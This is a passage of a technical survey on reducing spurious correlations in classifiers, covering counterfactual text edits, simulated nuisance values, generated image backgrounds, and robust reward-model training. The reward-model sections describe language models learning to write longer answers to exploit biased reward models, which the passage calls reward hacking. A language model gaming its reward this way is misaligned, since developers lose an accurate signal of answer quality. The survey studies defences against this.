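Any text the worker leaves unchanged then appears once with each label. In the original reviews, "romantic" predicted a positive label and "horror" a negative one. Workers had no reason to edit these words, so they no longer predict the label in the combined data.

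| Training data | Linear model, original reviews | Linear model, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 original reviews | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 original reviews and their edited versions | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

The edited test reviews also reflect the editors' habits, so results on other kinds of text are better evidence of robustness. BERT trained with the edited reviews was 85.1% accurate on Amazon reviews and 89.4% on Yelp reviews, compared with 80.0% and 85.3% when trained on the same amount of original data.

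The edits also show where the semantic features are. Kaushik and colleagues deleted the passages that workers had changed and trained on the rest with the original labels, which amounts to semantic corruption with a hand-drawn mask. Three simpler models then classified 58–60% of intact reviews correctly, so the remaining text still weakly predicted the label, but BERT scored 49.2%, no better than chance.

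For natural language inference, workers edited one sentence of a pair at a time, so the same hypothesis appears with different labels. This weakens the clues that a biased model would use when the premise is masked. A network given only the hypotheses scored 60.2% after training on 8,300 original pairs and 44.0% after training on the same number of pairs, most of them edited. Always predicting the most common label would score 34.7%.

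Editing is slow, at about five minutes per review, and the study cost roughly $10,800. The edits also leave traces, much like the seams that an image network can detect between shuffled squares. BERT distinguished edited reviews from original ones with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. A classifier could therefore treat "romantic" as a positive sign in text that looks original and a negative one in text that looks edited.

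Small edits may also lack variety. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) generated looser rewrites that change more of the text, and in some settings these improved sentiment classifiers more than the human edits did.

### Simulating other values of the nuisance

Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, keep the label and change the nuisance. Their main example is medical notes. Patients with certain conditions tend to see certain caregivers, so a classifier can learn to predict the condition from a caregiver's writing style. They try to estimate what every caregiver would have written about every patient. With N patients and K caregivers, the classifier h minimizes

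(1/NK) Σ_i Σ_c loss(h(x_i(c)), y_i)

where x_i(c) is the note about patient i in caregiver c's style. Every condition now appears equally often in every style, as in a nuisance-randomized distribution where all caregivers are equally common.

This requires a record of who wrote each note, and semantic features that are recoverable from the text. Estimating the missing notes takes further assumptions:

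- **Strong ignorability.** Once the auxiliary data are known, such as laboratory results and medications, the choice of caregiver reveals nothing more about what the note would say in any given style.
- **Positivity.** Each caregiver must have written notes about patients with each kind of auxiliary data, or there is nothing to learn the style from.
- **Constant effect**, for one version of the method. A caregiver changes the notes of all patients with the same auxiliary data in the same way.

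Suppose one caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records it. A model that imitates this caregiver without access to the measurements may insert false blood-pressure values into other patients' notes, treating high blood pressure as part of the caregiver's style.

The constant-effect version represents notes as vectors and uses an earlier note about each patient. To estimate patient i's final note by caregiver c, it finds a similar patient j whose final note c did write, and computes

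x_i(c) ≈ earlier note of i + (final note of j − earlier note of j)

If patient j's vector went from (2, 1) to (3, 4) and patient i's earlier note is (4, 0), adding j's change of (1, 3) gives an estimate of (5, 3) for i. The two patients must have the same label, or the change could carry j's condition into i's note. A second version uses a language model to rewrite the note in the style of matched examples.

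### When generated examples need less data than weights

Feder and colleagues compare upper limits on how far a classifier's error under the nuisance-randomized distribution can exceed its error on the weighted or augmented training data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess is at most

weighting: √(2 d₂ log(1/δ) / N) + d_∞ log(1/δ) / N

generated examples: √(log(1/δ) / N) + average distance + λ

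Here d₂ is the average squared weight and d_∞ is the largest weight. (The paper swaps the training and target distributions in both, but the standard bound for weighting needs the order used here.) The distance between the generated texts and the true ones is half the L1 distance used earlier. The last term, λ, is the added error from choosing the classifier that is best for the generated data.

Take two equally common labels and a pairing that holds in 99% of cases, which makes d₂ about 25 and d_∞ 50. With δ = 0.05 and λ = 0, the limits are:

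| Training examples | Weighting | Perfect generated examples | Generated examples at distance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.11 |

When data are scarce and the nuisance is strongly correlated with the label, generated examples give a better guarantee than weighting, even if the examples are flawed. More data do not reduce the generator's errors, so weighting eventually gives the better guarantee. Both guarantees are limits on the worst-case error and do not predict a model's actual error.

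The experiments support the first half of this argument. In a set of restaurant reviews where mentioning the food was correlated with the rating, ordinary training scored 64%, weighting 68% and the matched rewrites 75%. Adding reviews that a language model generated without this matching gave 62%. On the original reviews, without the added correlation, no method beat ordinary training's 85%. In a simulation with eight nuisance values, weighting did better than the generated examples only when those examples were badly wrong.

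### Generating new backgrounds

In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) replace the backgrounds in Waterbirds. One network finds the bird, another outlines it, and an image generator draws four new scenes around it, two with water and two with land. They then use a contrastive loss to train a network to give the same bird similar representations on different backgrounds. Finally, they fine-tune this network with group DRO, which requires group labels.

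The new images alone do not completely remove the pairing between birds and backgrounds. One image in five is an original, and 5% of the birds in the originals are on the unusual background. The other four are evenly split between backgrounds, so 41% of birds overall are on the unusual one. The paper's table of group sizes lists every group at five times its original size, apparently because it counts each new image under the background of the image it was made from.

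Worst-group accuracy was 92.5 ± 0.3%, compared with 70.8% for ordinary training. It fell to 89.6% without the contrastive stage and to 85.8% when every layer had the same learning rate, so the training recipe matters as much as the images. Last-layer retraining, which generates no images, reached 92.3 ± 0.4%. On this dataset, generating images has no clear advantage over retraining the last layer on a small balanced set with group labels.

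Redrawing everything outside a region assumes that nothing there defines the label, and the generator may also reproduce the spurious correlation. In *MaskMedPaint*, Jin, Gerych and Ghassemi (2024) studied skin photographs in which rulers mostly appeared beside melanomas. They kept each lesion and redrew the rest in the style of images from the setting where the classifier would be used. This added rulers to 39.3% of the benign images and removed them from 46.9% of the malignant ones. If every malignant original had a ruler and no benign one did, rulers would still appear in 53% of the new malignant images and 39% of the benign ones. The correlation may remain because the generator was trained on photographs with the class name in each prompt.

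Accuracy in the new setting rose from 14.6% to 34.4%. Blacking out everything except the lesion gave 38.5%, but the difference from 34.4% was within the margin of error. A reference classifier trained on more data with ruler annotations reached 74.2%. On chest X-rays, redrawing gave an AUC of 0.546, compared with 0.490 for ordinary training and 0.459 for blacking out.

### Generating rare combinations without group labels

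Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, avoid group labels by assuming that similar nuisances form clusters in the features of a pretrained network. Their method works as follows:

1. Within each class, cluster the training images by their CLIP features.
2. Fine-tune an image generator with the class name and a new learned word for each cluster.
3. Merge clusters whose learned words are very similar, then generate as many images as the training set contains, with each group's share inversely proportional to its size. A group of 25 images gets 40 times as many new images as one of 1,000.
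4. Train a classifier on the real and generated images together.
5. Refit its last layer on a second generated set with equal numbers from every group.

The table shows worst-group accuracy. MetaShift contains images of cats and dogs, and its test images show both animals in a setting that is absent from training.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
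| With generated images from a plain class prompt | 70.5% | 44.1% | 65.6% |
| With targeted generated images | 77.5% | 49.8% | 70.3% |
| Ordinary, last layer refitted on balanced generated images | 85.9% | 79.5% | 73.4% |
| Full method | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |

Plain prompts lowered accuracy on two datasets, plausibly because images generated from a waterbird prompt usually also contain water. The balanced set accounts for most of the gain, but its size matters. With only two images per cluster word, refitting on MetaShift gave 62.6% accuracy, lower than with ordinary training.

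The clusters matched the true groups well on Waterbirds, with a purity of 93.7%, but a small cluster can also reflect pose or lighting. If the clusters separated bird species instead of backgrounds, balancing them would not weaken the spurious correlation.

Small differences between generative methods mean little when the results come from different papers. Luo and colleagues list an earlier method, DDB, at 93.0% on Waterbirds, above their own result, while Yadav and colleagues list the same method at 88.4%.

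### Rewriting text automatically

*COBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) automates the editing of text. A language model first splits a text into short statements of subject, predicate and object, such as "their burger", "feels", "incredibly fresh". The method then finds the words that most affect the predictions of several classifiers. It treats a word as semantic if most of the classifiers rely on it, and as spurious if only a minority do. The language model changes the statements with semantic words to fit another label, keeps those with spurious words, and writes a new text from the result.

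Agreement among classifiers doesn't reliably show that a feature is semantic, because a strong nuisance can influence all of them. In some inference datasets, the word "not" predicts contradiction so well that most classifiers would probably use it, and the method would then count it as semantic. Developers can add known nuisances by hand, as Jin, Choi and colleagues did with gendered words.

On Kaushik and colleagues' edited film reviews, the method raised BERT's accuracy from 52.3% to 87.2%. But their own BERT model reached 88.3% on edited reviews after training on 19,000 original reviews alone, so an unusually weak baseline may explain much of the gain. With IMDB film reviews as training data and Yelp reviews as test data, the method raised AUC from 61.2% to 74.0%. Ordinary paraphrases by a language model raised it to 71.6%, which suggests that varied wording accounts for most of the improvement.

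### What each method must know

| Method | Knowledge required | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Edits by people | What the label means | The edits are recognizable or too simple |
| Simulated nuisance values | The nuisance of each example, and data that explain its relation to the label | The simulated examples are wrong, and more data do not help |
| New backgrounds | Where the object is, and that the rest is irrelevant | The generator links the background to the class |
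| Generated rare clusters | That the clusters follow the nuisance | The method balances the wrong feature |
| Rewriting by word importance | That classifiers disagree about spurious words | A shortcut that all classifiers share counts as meaning |
| Semantic corruption | The form or position of the semantic features | Semantic features leak, or too few examples break the pairing |

Any method that corrects one nuisance can leave a model more vulnerable to another, as in Alavi's experiment with backgrounds and watermarks. Edits that flip the label have an advantage here because they break the link between the label and everything the editor leaves unchanged, including nuisances that nobody has noticed.

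Generated images can also introduce a new shortcut. If most of them show waterbirds, a classifier can learn to predict "waterbird" from traces the generator leaves in them. Yadav and colleagues avoid this by making the same number of new images from every photograph.

### Reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model to give better ones. It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt in which someone has marked the better answer. A common version gives each answer a score r and estimates

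probability that answer 1 is better = σ(r(prompt, answer 1) − r(prompt, answer 2))

where σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The label is the preference, and typical nuisances are length and formatting. If the preferred answer is the longer one in 80% of pairs, a reward model can be right 80% of the time by counting words. The language model may then learn to write longer answers instead of better ones, which is a form of reward hacking.

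*HARVE* (2026) found that reward models still fail severely on some kinds of known weakness. It tested eight models on 1,203 pairs, each containing a good answer and one that exploits one of 13 kinds of weakness.

### Answers from other prompts

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, create new training pairs by mixing answers from different prompts. They combine each prompt and its two answers with four answers to two other prompts, then label the new pairs by these rules:

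- An answer written for the prompt beats an answer written for another prompt.
- Two answers written for other prompts tie.

Six answers form 15 pairs. One is the original, eight match an answer to this prompt with one from elsewhere, and six are ties.

Suppose 60% of preferred answers and 40% of rejected ones contain bold text. Among original pairs where only one answer has bold text, that answer wins 69% of the time. In the eight mixed pairs, preferred and rejected answers appear equally often on each side, so bold text is equally common among winners and losers. Across all nine pairs with a winner, the answer with bold text wins only 52% of the time.

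Liu, Xiong and colleagues kept only the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model was clearly wrong or uncertain. They then used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers from a language model. With the new reward model, the average length of the chosen answers fell from 2,992 to 1,770 characters, and their length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 40.5% to 62.8%.

The paper's claim to prove that the added pairs remove any effect of style on the preference is also too strong. A flexible reward model can fit all the pairs by ranking answers by relevance first and using style only when both answers suit the prompt. The ties penalize the use of style only when both answers are irrelevant, and leaving them out changed the results little.

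The labelling rules can also be wrong, because they depend on a rejected answer still being acceptable. If people rejected an answer because it was dangerous, a harmless answer to another question may be preferable.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) combines a similar idea with counterfactual edits in a method called Crome. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a prompt, such as factual accuracy, then rewrites answers to make one quality better or worse. These edits can change length too, so Crome also places pairs of answers under an unrelated question and trains the reward model to score them as ties.

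The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models choose the better answer. Both experiments started from the same 9-billion-parameter language model but used different training data.

| Experiment and method | Average | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Xiong and colleagues: ordinary | 80.6% | 51.5% | 78.5% | 94.6% |
| Liu, Xiong and colleagues: answers from other prompts | 84.2% | 65.6% | 83.9% | 90.6% |
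| Srivastava and colleagues: ordinary | 81.2% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| Srivastava and colleagues: answers from other prompts | 82.5% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Srivastava and colleagues: Crome | 87.8% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

Answers from other prompts improved scores on difficult chat in both experiments, but their effects on safety and reasoning went in opposite directions. Crome had the best average, though with some other models it scored below the simpler method on difficult chat.

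Other methods go beyond mixing or rewriting answers. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) found that answers from other prompts were effective, and it trains on answers designed to fool the reward model. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) limits how much information about an answer reaches the final score. *HARVE* removes directions associated with reward hacking from the model's last layer without changing the training data.

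### Scoring an answer without its prompt

The following comparison with premise masking is this report's analysis, not a finding from the papers. A prompt is much like the premise in natural language inference, and an answer is much like the hypothesis. If a model that sees only the two answers can predict which one people preferred, it may be using length or formatting. Liu, Xiong and colleagues come close to this idea when they note that preferences under an unrelated prompt would help estimate the bias.

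Crome's ties apply the same idea directly in the loss. Replacing the question is a corruption, and the loss for a tie,

−½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

where d is the difference between the two scores, is the uniform-label loss described earlier with two labels. It therefore has the same weakness, because a reward model could learn to recognize mismatched questions and continue to use style elsewhere.

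A biased model that sees only the answers could instead be used to reweight the original pairs. If the longer answer wins 80% of the time and the biased model relies on length alone, pairs where the longer answer wins get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and the others get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so each group has half the total weight. Unlike the mixed pairs, this correction applies where both answers suit the prompt, so the model being trained could not avoid it by checking relevance first.

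The main danger is leakage, because false statements, poor grammar and dangerous instructions are often visible without the prompt, and a capable biased model may be able to infer the question from the answers. Exact weights would then train the reward model to ignore some of the qualities it is supposed to measure. Restricting the biased model to length and formatting would be safer, but would correct only for nuisances that developers already know about.
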